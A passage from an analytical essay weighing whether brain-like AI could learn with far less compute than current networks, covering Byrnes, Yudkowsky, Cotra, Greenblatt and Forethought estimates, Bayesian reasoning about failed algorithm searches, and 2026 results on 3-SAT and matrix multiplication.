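Byrnes's argument can't depend on the brain using less compute per thought, because in his own comparison with GPT-3, a language model from 2020, the brain uses more. If a tenth of the cortex handles language and related concepts, and a thought takes 0.3 seconds, each thought takes about 3 × 10^12 FLOP. He estimates that one step of GPT-3's training takes 3 × 10^11 FLOP, a tenth as much. At 6 FLOP for each of GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, the step would actually take about 10^12 FLOP, a third as much as a thought. By either figure, the brain could learn with less compute overall only by learning from far fewer steps.

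Memory could be a harder limit than arithmetic. Byrnes argued in 2023 that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of information, despite its 100 trillion synapses. In 2024, after readers reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books, Byrnes raised the figure to 100 gigabytes, more than a gaming card's own memory can hold. He also conceded that a learner needs much more capacity than it takes to store the useful information it ends up with, because it must track many hypotheses that turn out to be false. Cannell thinks training would take about 1,000 graphics chips for this reason. Byrnes still kept his estimate of a 75% chance that one gaming PC from early 2023 could run an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann.

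That estimate assumes about three years of improvement after people learn how to build such a system, so the first version could need a lot more compute. In July 2026 he added a note to *Foom & Doom 1* on whether this improvement would be slow. He argued that the long series of efficiency gains in language models came largely from their dependence on huge amounts of data and compute, which brain-like AI wouldn't share. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* adds that researchers could test ideas quickly if training runs needed little compute. This is reasonable if training does need little compute, but it assumes that condition and so isn't evidence for it.

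Ajeya Cotra, who wrote a 2020 forecast of AI progress for the funder Open Philanthropy, made the opposite adjustment. She put a human lifetime at 10^24 FLOP and multiplied by about 1,000, partly because existing networks need far more data than people do and partly because human inventions usually take more energy to make than their natural counterparts. Byrnes answers that a brain-like algorithm would need about as little data as a brain. He also objects that converting neurons into FLOP already accounts for the inefficiency of human technology. Chips doing 10^15 FLOP/s might draw 200 kilowatts, while a brain draws about 20 watts, so multiplying again would count the same inefficiency twice. He is right about the double counting. His answer about data assumes that someone has found the brain's algorithm, which is reasonable when estimating how much compute it would need but doesn't help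 decide whether people will find it.

### Yudkowsky's stronger claim

Byrnes doesn't expect AI's basic design to be far more efficient than the brain's. When people propose a better way to organise intelligence, he usually thinks the brain already does it or does something better. He estimates that leaving out irrelevant abilities such as smell would save perhaps a factor of two, and he expects larger savings only from better hardware and from tuning the design for science.

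Yudkowsky expects a better basic design. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he wrote that the brain's software is not even 1% as efficient as the theoretical maximum. That implies that software could be more than 100 times as efficient as the brain's, and he sets no upper limit. He has also said that a superintelligence could probably run human-level intelligence on a 286, a 1982 computer chip. He was talking about the compute needed to run a mind, not to train one, so his percentage can't simply be applied to the training totals above.

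His first reason is speed. Neurons usually fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain can fit only about 100 sequential steps into a quick act of perception. It compensates by doing a vast number of operations at once. A fast serial computer can imitate a slow parallel one by doing the same operations in turn, but a slow parallel computer often can't imitate a fast serial one, because some calculations need the result of one step before the next can begin. A builder who can use a billion sequential steps a second therefore has more options than evolution had, and some of them should need less compute.

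This is correct, but we can't infer from it how much less compute would be needed. Even an algorithm that needs far fewer operations might take just as long on the hardware people use. A gaming card reaches 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s only by doing tens of thousands of operations in each clock cycle, and an algorithm made of long chains of dependent steps would leave most of the card idle.

Yudkowsky's second reason is that transistors are more precise than neurons. Transistors can add two 16-bit numbers exactly, while neurons are noisy and would need many more parts to do it. This advantage is enormous for arithmetic but may be small for learning, since developers often train and run networks with low-precision numbers and lose little performance.

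He then compares the brain with ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the cell's main energy carrier. The enzyme is over 1.5 billion years old and close to perfectly efficient. Brains are much younger, and by his figures their computation uses about half a million times more energy than thermodynamics requires. The software for general intelligence is younger still, so evolution has had even less time to improve it.

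The energy figure is about hardware. A neuron uses energy to move a signal along a fibre without calculating anything, and that waste doesn't affect how many operations its algorithm needs. The point about age is better because it applies to software, but its strength depends on what evolved recently. If human intelligence runs on a learning algorithm that all mammals share, as both Byrnes and Cannell suppose, that algorithm has had far longer to improve than human language or science has.

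Chess gives Yudkowsky's version some support. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, pointed out in 2018 that a computation much smaller than an insect's brain can play chess far better than any person. Byrnes checked the comparison and found it plausible, since a network with fewer than 50 million parameters can play at a superhuman level and a honey bee has about a billion synapses. Christiano thought it conceivable that a brain as sophisticated as a crow's, but designed for science, could outdo human scientists. People did not evolve to do science, so their brains may be badly suited to it. But science requires much more knowledge of the world than chess does, and even a small chess network can take a lot of compute to train.

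Yudkowsky also argues that the compute needed for AI depends on what its builders know, and that nobody can infer it from the brain. He disputed Cotra's assumption that better algorithms would halve the compute requirement every two or three years. If that were a good description of the past, he wrote, researchers could have matched GPT-2, a language model from 2019, using methods from before the transformer and only about twice the compute. Later experiments by Gundlach and colleagues support him, since their transformers beat LSTMs by much more than a factor of two.

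He was less successful at predicting what would come next. He expected that if AGI took until 2040, it would come from an algorithm that used compute differently, though he allowed that known methods might be enough by 2025. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, concludes that events mostly vindicated Cotra's assumptions against her critics, even though her dates, centred on the 2050s, now look too late. AI progressed faster than she forecast through larger networks trained by gradient descent.

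Different discoveries would undermine the two versions. If neuroscientists showed that the cortex runs a close relative of backpropagation and uses as much compute as a large training run, Byrnes would lose his existence proof, but Yudkowsky could still argue that both methods are poor. Proof that no learner can do much better than the brain would refute Yudkowsky's version but not necessarily Byrnes's. The two also differ on how soon people might succeed. Byrnes has guessed that the next kind of AI is 5 to 25 years away. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be surprised if human ingenuity eventually got AGI onto a home computer from 1995, but that coming close might take a hundred years or a thousand.

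### If language models don't stall

Byrnes believes that language models will never reach superintelligence, however much developers add to them. He thinks nearly all their power comes from imitating human text, so existing human knowledge naturally limits what they can do. People don't have this limit. For example, deaf children in Nicaragua who had not been exposed to a grammatical language created one themselves, and he doubts that a language model trained without any grammatical text would do the same.

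Events in 2026 are strong evidence that AI models aren't limited to existing human knowledge. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). The model can't have copied the proof from its training text, because nobody had found one before.

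Byrnes can still reply that mathematics is unusually well suited to training language models. A computer can check a proof, so developers can reward correct proofs in training even when no person knows the answer. There is no quick way to check a business plan, and no language model is known to have passed his billion-dollar-company test. His prediction is still unresolved, but the reason he gave for it is now much weaker.

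The claim about efficiency doesn't depend on that prediction, because a brain uses the same number of operations whether or not language models succeed. Their success would make the comparison clearer, since both learners would have reached the same standard. If a model trained with 10^26 FLOP matched a person at everything, and Byrnes is right that a brain needs at most 10^23, the brain would be at least 1,000 times more efficient. Some of the model's compute would have gone into knowledge that no single person has, so the fair figure would be lower.

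Byrnes would lose a reason to think that the cortex works on a different principle, since the most visible sign of one was that people could do things language models couldn't. As the models learn to do more of those things, his case rests increasingly on how little data people need and on his low estimate of the brain's compute. Language models might also find the missing algorithm themselves. Byrnes thinks they will be no more than useful research tools, like earlier software, but he says being wrong about that would hardly matter to him, because he is concerned with what happens after someone finds the algorithm.

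## The view that large gains remain but will come in many steps

One can agree with Byrnes that learning algorithms could improve enormously and still doubt that one discovery will bring most of the improvement. On this view, people may one day have a method a thousand times as efficient as today's, but only after developing a series of weaker versions, each useful. Twenty improvements of 41% each multiply to a factor of about 1,000, and twenty doublings to about a million.

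Paul Christiano made the best-known argument for this view in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*, which was about how suddenly AI would change the world, not how much compute it would need. He was reviving and adding to older arguments by the economist Robin Hanson, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Christiano argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that would already transform the economy almost as much. He therefore expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

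### The argument from weaker precursors

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, applied this reasoning to undiscovered algorithms in a reply to *Foom & Doom 1* in June 2025. He doesn't assume that language models will lead all the way to superintelligence. He expects even a very different method to appear first in a weak form, because its inventors won't yet know how to do each part most efficiently. The weak form might need 1,000 times the compute of a human lifetime to match top experts, though it would already beat people at some specific tasks.

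If a lifetime takes 10^23 FLOP, the most that Byrnes allows, this first version would need 10^26, about as much as the largest training runs of 2025. Only a few companies could train it, and they would have good reasons to if it earned money or improved their language models. The results would draw in more researchers, who would remove the inefficiencies one by one. Greenblatt expects someone to use a very large cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

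He also doubts that a simple algorithm would be quick to perfect. He says a 30-page guide could explain much of how modern language models work, but developing them took many years of research.

Even if a weak version exists, the argument doesn't show that anyone would pay for it. A company won't use 10^26 FLOP on a method that has shown no benefit in small trials, and an improvement that depends on scale may show no benefit in trials that small. Yudkowsky made a similar objection when he and Christiano debated the 2018 essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He accepted that a slightly worse AI would probably come first in some sense, but said it might not be the one whose results persuade a company's board to invest $100 million.

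### Whether a partial version would be useful

Byrnes agrees that brain-like AI will work badly before it works well, but he expects the bad versions to look unimportant. By the time one looks impressive, he thinks, its developers will have almost finished. By "impressive" he means helping with AI research, opening up large new markets or at least being visibly intelligent. Language models already do all this, so he expects a new method to get little attention until it can do things they can't. He compares its likely status shortly before superintelligence to that of probabilistic programming today, which wins on a few benchmarks and has some commercial uses, but most people ignore it. He expects the rest of the work to take two years at most, and thinks a single training run might be enough.

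This explains well why people might overlook the early versions. The language models of late 2026 are much stronger than those of June 2025, so a new method now has to do more to stand out. But the argument doesn't explain why so little work would remain afterwards. Another commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* suggested that the brain might depend on, say, 20 separate innovations, each hard to work out. Researchers who had found some of them might have an AI that was very expensive to run, or only as capable as an unskilled worker, and still need years to find the rest.

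Byrnes expects neuroscience to shorten that work. He argues that once people understand in outline how the brain figures things out, they can draw on 100,000 existing papers for the details. Greenblatt thinks this could happen but probably won't, at least before AI can do the research.

The same commenter gave a reason to expect useful partial versions. Evolution works by small changes, each of which has to help the animal, so the brain's algorithm should consist of parts that are useful without the later ones. A third participant objected with the example of the steam engine, which engineers developed through many cruder machines that worked. Someone who takes apart a modern engine and copies the pieces in an arbitrary order may still have nothing that works until the last piece is in place. The objection is fair if researchers copy the brain piece by piece, but they are more likely to follow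 evolution's pattern if they build crude, complete learners and improve them, as they did with neural networks.

An ability that is useful to an animal may not be useful to a company that already has language models. A program that learned as well as a rat would be a major scientific result and might be valuable in robotics, but it couldn't write software. The commenter also admitted that one innovation could account for most of the total value even if all the earlier ones helped a little.

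In a related example, Yudkowsky wrote that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain technology that people have, but nowhere near 10% of people's effect on the world. Christiano's explanation is that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers will aim for it at every stage. Yudkowsky replied that the step from apes to people still shows that a small change in design can bring a huge increase in generality.

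He is right about that, but the example concerns ability and its effects, not compute. Cannell estimates that people have about ten times the training compute of other primates. A modest increase that crosses an important threshold can change the world without cutting the compute needed for learning by a factor of a thousand.

### Adding imitation

Greenblatt's second reason to expect a gradual arrival is that developers could combine a new method with existing ones. Even if the brain relies much less on imitation than language models do, its algorithm might perform better with some changes and 10^26 FLOP of imitation training on the best available data. Developers would try this because it would give them useful results sooner.

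Byrnes thinks adding learning by imitation would do more harm than good. He imagines a smart person, Alice, with an added module that makes her repeat whatever she hears other people say in a similar situation. Normally she would notice that she hadn't understood something and ask about it, but the module would get in the way of that. He accepts that predicting what others would say helps Alice, but he counts this as a different kind of learning.

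Greenblatt answers that language models don't simply repeat their training data. Training on miscellaneous code, for example, makes them better at many other things. He cares less about the label than about whether a new learner could use human data somehow. His position seems stronger, since Byrnes himself expects brain-like AI to learn from people in a loose sense. But even if a half-finished algorithm could learn from a large store of human text, it might not be better than an ordinary language model trained on the same text.

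### Passing through the human range

Byrnes compares brain-like AI with AlphaZero, which started with no human games to copy. Reaching the level of a skilled player took a lot of work, and becoming far better than any person took little more. Greenblatt checked this against a training run of AlphaGo Zero, a closely related program. Between hours 15 and 40, its rating rose from about that of the thousandth-best human player to somewhat above that of the best. By hour 40 it had used less than three times as much compute as it had by hour 15.

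He warns that progress within one run can look misleadingly fast, partly because developers with more compute should use a larger network. He estimates that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much compute. He puts these levels 5.5 standard deviations of human ability apart and estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds 2 to 4 standard deviations.

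For AI that matches top human experts more generally, he expects each tenfold increase in compute to add only about 1.2. If that rate held across the whole gap, crossing it would take roughly 40,000 times as much compute. A more efficient algorithm could provide part of that factor, but providing all of it at once would take a very large gain. However, the 1.2 is a forecast, and the evidence from Go covers only one game.

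Byrnes adds that today's language models resemble the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, which were fairly good but limited. Greenblatt points out that this comparison suggests a different future from the one Byrnes expects. Language models would first automate a substantial share of human work, and the new method would then overtake the best people over a year or two, using vast amounts of compute.

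The two sides disagree about how useful a half-finished method would be. The gain can arrive in steps only if partial versions improve existing AI and somebody notices and funds more work. A sudden gain would require partial versions to be nearly worthless compared with language models, and the missing parts to be quick to find once the method starts to work. Nobody has a half-finished version of the brain's algorithm to test, so both sides reason from analogies.

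### Forethought's estimate of the headroom

Neither side's argument depends on how large the total gain could be. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has tried to estimate it. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which it labels a rough research note, concludes that better software could be worth about 12 orders of magnitude of compute. The calculation runs:

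1. A human lifetime of learning takes 10^24 FLOP.
2. GPT-6 will take 10^29 FLOP to train, if it exceeds GPT-4 by as much as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2.
3. If each of GPT-6's operations is as useful as one of the brain's, the brain learns 5 orders of magnitude more efficiently.
4. Better data and better algorithms than the brain's would add another 4 to 10.
5. The total is 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

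The first figure is an estimate that multiplies 10^15 FLOP/s by 30 years. Byrnes's figure for the brain is at least ten times lower, and the top of Carlsmith's range is a hundred times higher, so the 5 could be anywhere from 3 to 6 or more. The second figure is a projection made in March 2025, when the largest training runs were at least a hundred times smaller.

The third step is an assumption. The comparison fails without it, because a developer can make the gap between two training totals as large as it likes by spending more. Five months later, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) started instead from an AI able to take over AI research after 10^28 FLOP of training. That reduced the gap to 4 orders of magnitude, with a range of 2 to 6. They again assumed that the AI's operations would be as useful as a brain's, because this roughly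 fits their definition of such a system, which has 30 copies for every human researcher, each thinking 30 times as fast.

### How much of the gain comes from data

Davidson and Houlden attribute the further 4 to 10 orders of magnitude to seven factors. The table converts their ranges into orders of magnitude, counting a factor of 3 as half an order.

| Possible improvement on human learning | Range | Orders of magnitude |
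|---|---|---|
| Data: enough of it for a brain's size | 10 to 100,000 | 1 to 5 |
| Data: more of it relevant to the job | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Data: higher quality | 3 to 300 | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| Algorithm: free of the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 | 0.5 to 2 |
| Algorithm: combining and extending the best human variations | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Algorithm: fundamental improvements in learning | 3 to 30 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
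| Algorithm: better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |

The ranges add up to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 was extremely high and suspected some double counting, so they lowered the top to 10. Before that change, data accounted for 2 to 8.5 orders of magnitude and the algorithm for 2 to 5.5. If the same shares apply to 7, the midpoint of the lowered range, only about 3 of Forethought's 12 orders of magnitude come from an algorithm better than the brain's. Coordination between copies makes a team more capable, but it may not make any single copy learn more efficiently.

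The largest factor is also the most carefully calculated. Davidson and Houlden assume that a brain receives one data point per second, or about 10^9 in 30 years. At the Chinchilla ratio of roughly 20 tokens per parameter, a network with as many parameters as a brain has synapses would need two million times as much data. Using the Chinchilla scaling law, Tamay Besiroglu calculated that a smaller network trained on more data could match the brain's performance with 4.5 orders of magnitude less compute. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the law may not apply to brains.

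Another reason to doubt this factor is that GPT-6 would already have plenty of data. If the brain learns 5 orders of magnitude more efficiently despite having far too little data, a brain-like learner with enough data would be 6 to 10 orders of magnitude more efficient than GPT-6, and most of that advantage would have to come from its algorithm. This is a much stronger claim than Byrnes's thousandfold one. It seems more likely that a shortage of data reduces the brain's efficiency much less than it would reduce a transformer's.

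Most of the other ranges are based on judgement. For human variation, a rough calculation equates a doubling of lifetime compute with 30 IQ points, so 100 points correspond to a factor of 10. Freedom from the brain's physical constraints is expected to help because signals in the brain travel slowly and each synapse can respond only to what happens nearby, while a computer can adjust a whole network at once. These differences are real, but they don't show how large the gain would be, and computer chips have constraints of their own.

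In an online discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a critic asked why fundamental improvements should bring a gain of 3 to 30 times rather than 3 million. Davidson replied that this category covers all other possible improvements and that its estimate is "especially ungrounded". He had interviewed people about how learning could become more efficient than in the brain, asked them to guess the gains, and had others review the results. He agreed that the range for the total should probably be much wider. He still thought the exercise was informative because it turned up several large improvements when it could have turned up none.

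### More ability or less compute

Forethought's figures fit the view that gains will come in many steps, but they aren't evidence for it, because the model behind them assumes steady progress. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) counts everything from new paradigms to better prompts as software, but its analysis relies on ordinary improvements with no sudden jumps. Davidson and Houlden also leave radical paradigm shifts out of their model. They give about a 20% chance that AI systems doing the research would fit more than ten years of progress into one year. They think thirty years of progress in one year would be more likely to come from a paradigm shift than from 30 orders of magnitude of efficiency gains.

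Davidson and Houlden's estimate is for a training run of fixed size, which they say better software could make as productive as a much larger run with the old software. The question here is how far developers could cut the compute and keep the same ability. Davidson and Houlden say in a footnote that this saving could be much smaller, because any given ability needs some minimum amount of computation.

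If we read the 12 orders of magnitude as a reduction in training compute, 10^29 FLOP becomes 10^17, which is Cannell's figure for a honey bee. One RTX 4090 would finish that training in 20 minutes, or in about a second at the top of Forethought's range.

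## How far a failed search lowers the probability

Researchers have worked on learning algorithms for seventy years without publishing one that needs a thousand times less compute than today's networks. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes lists the obvious objection to his own view, which is that if a much more powerful kind of AI existed, someone would have found it by now. We can use Bayesian inference to work out how much weight this objection deserves.

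Let p be the probability, before any search, that a far better algorithm exists. Let c be the search coverage, the probability that the search would have found the algorithm if it exists. A search can come back empty in two ways. Either the algorithm exists and the searchers missed it, which has probability p(1 − c), or it doesn't exist, which has probability 1 − p. These add up to 1 − pc, so the probability that the algorithm exists, given the failure, is

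p(1 − c) / (1 − pc)

| Probability before the search | c = 0.1 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.9 | c = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.08 |

The rule is simpler in terms of odds, which a failed search multiplies by 1 − c. A search with coverage 0.9 therefore divides the odds by ten, whatever they were before. Someone who starts with a probability of 0.9 and thinks the search was thorough (c = 0.9) ends up at 0.47, the same as someone who starts at 0.5 and thinks it was superficial (c = 0.1). Hardly anyone can defend a particular value of p, so it is more useful to argue about c.

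In the comments on Cannell's *Brain Efficiency*, a critic argued that Cannell had no significant evidence against the existence of a far more efficient algorithm, except that neither evolution nor people had found one. The critic admitted to having little evidence for such an algorithm either, and thought the question came down largely to priors. But if evolution and people had both searched thoroughly, their failure to find one would be very strong evidence that it doesn't exist.

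The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan may have acquired unusually good ways of thinking about numbers through the same learning procedure that everyone has. Another commenter thought that geniuses like him were strong evidence for algorithms unknown to evolution, because they got much better results from ordinary human hardware, but the commenter confused a learning algorithm with what it learns.

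### Existing and being within reach

Some algorithms are much easier to find than others, which a single value of c does not reflect. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a far better algorithm exists. If it does, it is equally likely to be easy to find, with a 90% chance of discovery in a decade of research, or hard to find, with a 10% chance. Overall coverage is then 0.5, and a decade without success lowers the probability that the algorithm exists to 33%. But if it exists, it is now nine times as likely to be hard to find as easy. A second decade of the same research therefore has only a 6% chance of finding it, compared with 25% for the first.

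So a failed search lowers the chance of finding the algorithm soon much more than it lowers the chance that the algorithm exists. It therefore counts more against Byrnes, who guesses that the next kind of AI is 5 to 25 years away, than against Yudkowsky, who allows that the best algorithms might take centuries to find.

Tom Davidson, who later worked on the headroom estimates with Houlden, used a smoother version of this rule in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy on "semi-informative priors". He wanted to know when AGI would arrive, and he deliberately ignored most specific knowledge about AI. He treated each year since 1956, when AI research became a field, as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. If the first trial succeeds with probability f, then after n failures the next one succeeds, in the simplest version, with probability

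1 / (1/f + n)

With f = 1/300, Davidson's central figure, the chance of success is 1 in 300 in the first year and 1 in 370 after 70 years of failure. Someone who had given the first year an even chance would lower that to 1 in 72 after the same 70 years. A long failure therefore lowers the estimate sharply for people who expected early success but only slightly for people who always thought the problem was hard.

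Calendar years are a poor measure of effort, because far more people work on AI now than in 1956. Davidson also tried counting each 1% increase in the total research done as one trial. When the field grows quickly, a single year contains many trials, which raises the chance of success in that year but also makes failures accumulate faster. His rule assumes that success is possible. That is reasonable for AGI, since people have general intelligence, but a method a million times as efficient as today's may not exist.

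### Why researchers could have missed it

Many attempts give high coverage only if they are independent. If 100 teams each have a 1% chance of finding the algorithm and pursue unrelated ideas, their combined coverage is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. If they instead pursue variants of ten ideas, and all the variants of an idea succeed or fail together, their combined coverage is about 10%.

Most teams today work on neural networks trained by gradient descent. In the discussion of *Foom & Doom 1*, one reader argued that newer architectures that only match the transformer must share a bottleneck with it, so most gains must come from scale. Another replied that the bottleneck might lie in the whole approach. The AI researcher François Chollet thinks OpenAI set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, because its success drew researchers into language models and led companies to stop publishing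 their best work. If he is right, coverage has recently grown much less than the number of AI researchers.

A company that found a far better algorithm might keep it secret, and outsiders would count that search as another failure. If a search has an 80% chance of finding such an algorithm when one exists, and the finder has a 50% chance of announcing it, outsiders have only a 40% chance of learning about it. An apparent failure should therefore lower their probability that the algorithm exists by less than if every success were announced.

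Chips also influence what researchers try. In a 2020 essay, Sara Hooker used the term "hardware lottery" to describe how researchers can adopt an idea because it suits the available hardware and software, even if another idea is better. Graphics chips are very good at multiplying large blocks of numbers, which is most of what a neural network does. A method that accesses memory irregularly might perform a tenth as many operations and still take longer to run, and researchers who judge methods by time and cost would drop it.

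Researchers may try the right idea without recognising it. They had backpropagation in the 1980s, but many preferred other methods until AlexNet won an image-recognition contest in 2012, by which time larger datasets and faster chips were available. An algorithm whose advantage grows with scale could go unrecognised in the same way if it performed worse than other methods in every small trial.

Until recently, few people could afford more than small trials. According to a 2025 reply to Byrnes's essay, 3 × 10^23 FLOP, perhaps as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime, cost about $200,000 and was expected to cost $30,000 within five years. If a better algorithm shows its advantage only at that scale, most of the failed attempts of the past seventy years were too small to reveal it.

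Finally, there are far too many possible programs to find the algorithm by trying them at random. A program of 20 kilobytes, the size assumed earlier for a short program that defines and trains a transformer, is a string of 160,000 bits, and about 10^48,000 such strings exist. A million researchers trying ten programs a day for seventy years would try fewer than 10^12. But researchers keep what works, change it and use theory to rule out most of the alternatives. We can therefore infer little about c from the number of programs unless we also know how well these methods work and how many good algorithms there are.

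### Why they probably would have found some of them

A much more efficient algorithm would be worth a lot of money. A company that could cut a 10^26 FLOP training run to 10^23 FLOP could produce the same model with a thousandth of the computation, or use its existing chips to train a much stronger one. Byrnes concedes that when a technology could make a lot of money, people rarely discover a huge improvement that they could have made many years earlier. His exceptions are wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, the 2025 "torpedo" baseball bat and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. None of these is much like AI. Suitcase makers didn't have large numbers of researchers looking for a better suitcase, and the torpedo bat is at most a modest improvement.

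A general learning algorithm would also be useful in many fields at once. People working on speech, translation, robotics and protein structure have all looked for better ways to learn from data, and any of them could have found such an algorithm. Computer scientists use similar reasoning about P versus NP, the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) includes notes from about 2024 that give reasons for thinking the answer is no. The first is that many people have looked for fast algorithms and failed, and the notes add, "This is not mathematical evidence but it is worth noting." They put more weight on the fact that a fast algorithm for one of the hardest of these problems would give fast algorithms for all of them, so the failures in many separate fields are failures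 to find the same thing.

The belief that P≠NP is more than a habit if the failures to refute it come from different people trying different things. Aaronson reports in *The Scientific Case for P≠NP* that doubters dismiss the belief as the dogma of so-called experts, and at least one accomplished specialist, Dick Lipton, publicly recommends agnosticism. Learning algorithms have no theorem that ties different fields together as tightly as NP-completeness does. Most of those fields have also adopted neural networks since 2012, which makes their recent failures less independent.

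Failure to find a more efficient algorithm is stronger evidence against a millionfold gain than against a tenfold one, unless the obstacle is having the idea in the first place. An algorithm that matched a 10^26 FLOP model with a millionth of the compute would need 10^20 FLOP, which one RTX 4090 gaming card can perform in two weeks. The fastest supercomputer of 2008 could have done it in a little over a day. Anyone who had the right program could have found the hardware to try it, and the result would have been impossible to overlook. An algorithm that is only ten times as efficient would need 10^25 FLOP to match the same model, so few people could test it at full scale, and at small scale it might look like one more minor improvement.

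### Better algorithms that experts had missed

Mathematicians have sometimes wrongly inferred from a long failure to find a faster algorithm that none exists. In 1960 Andrey Kolmogorov, a leading mathematician, conjectured that multiplying two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps, as the method taught in school does. People had multiplied that way for thousands of years, and it seemed that someone would have found a faster method if one existed. Anatoly Karatsuba, a student who heard Kolmogorov present the conjecture at a seminar, found one within about a week. It takes about n^1.58 steps, and software still uses it for very long numbers. Hardly anyone had looked for a faster method in those thousands of years, so few of the possible methods had been tried.

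Specialists had looked much harder at 3-SAT. The task is to decide whether n true-or-false variables can be set so that every condition on a list holds, where each condition is an OR of three variables or their negations. Trying every setting takes about 2^n steps. Cleverer algorithms reduced the 2 to about 1.3, but the growth was still exponential. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that no algorithm could avoid such growth. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) says researchers studied the hypothesis because many other hardness results follow from it.

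In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the exponential time hypothesis, using AI models that worked independently. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with 14 million tokens of output and no human input. OpenAI's version takes roughly 2^(n log log n / √log n) steps, and the exponent shrinks relative to n as n grows. Fortnow and Gasarch note that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days. In November Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass added a refutation they call elementary, cited in *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026).

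This supports Byrnes in two ways. Twenty-seven years of failure turned out to be weak evidence against a better algorithm, and the algorithm wasn't especially hard to explain once found. But it doesn't support the idea that undiscovered algorithms save compute in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm does an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, while the observable universe contains only about 2^266 atoms. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) looks for better thresholds, but concludes that no algorithm of this general type can beat the best older methods on formulas with fewer than about 2^6000 variables.

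*Another Step Towards Optiland* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) predicts that in practical 3-SAT programs, the new algorithm will never beat the standard method, which learns a new condition each time it runs into a contradiction. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) falls back on a weaker hypothesis from 1990, which still rules out an algorithm that takes, say, 2^(n^0.99) steps. This is a sensible response, because one unexpected improvement is little reason to expect a much larger one.

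### A search that ended with a proof

A faster way to multiply matrices would speed up the training of neural networks, since most of the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication. The obvious method for two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ operations. In 1969 Volker Strassen reduced the exponent from 3 to 2.81, and others spent decades reducing it further. The table shows what each exponent would mean for matrices with a million rows and columns, ignoring constant factors.

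| Year | Exponent | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1969 | 3 | 10^18 |
| 1969 | 2.81 | 7 × 10^16 |
| 1990 | 2.376 | 1.8 × 10^14 |
| 2024 | 2.371 | 1.7 × 10^14 |
| 2026 | 2.25 | 3 × 10^13 |

All the improvements between 1990 and 2024 together reduced the number of operations at this size by about 6%. In autumn 2026, OpenAI reduced it another fivefold, so the small gains had not meant that the search was nearly over. Much of the earlier work had refined a single approach, which began with Strassen and an identity that Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd published in 1990. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) credits OpenAI with a different starting point, the multiplication of polynomials.

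Pass's own version begins with a trick that takes only a few lines to write down. Suppose we want to multiply a polynomial A by each of c + 1 others. We instead multiply A by c differences between neighbours, each of the form P₁ − zP₂. When we add the results with suitable shifts, the middle terms cancel, leaving only the products of A with the first and last polynomials. We can work out the rest from the first product and the products we computed, so c multiplications give all c + 1 products. Pass, generalising OpenAI's construction, also uses the empty gap between the two surviving products to recover part of one more. Applying this in many variables at once increases the small saving, and the exponent approaches 9/4.

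Many specialists expected the true exponent of matrix multiplication to be 2, but on 24 November OpenAI proved that it is exactly 9/4. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, distinguishes this proof from an earlier result by Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam. They had shown only that OpenAI's October method could not go below 9/4, so another method might still have done better. The November proof covers every possible algorithm, so no search, however long, will find one with an exponent below 9/4.

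If researchers showed that training neural networks by gradient descent can't get much more efficient, they would not have ruled out other ways of learning. Their result would be limited in the same way as that of Amanov and colleagues, which applies to only one method of multiplying matrices.

Even the fivefold saving is only theoretical. Pass calls the algorithm "galactic" because its constant factors are so large that it would save computation only on matrices far too big for any computer. The exponent measures how fast the amount of computation grows as problems get ever larger, whereas the question about AI is how much compute it takes to reach one particular level of ability. A new learning algorithm could therefore be a great theoretical advance without reducing the compute needed for training.

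### Whether the Riemann proof is simple

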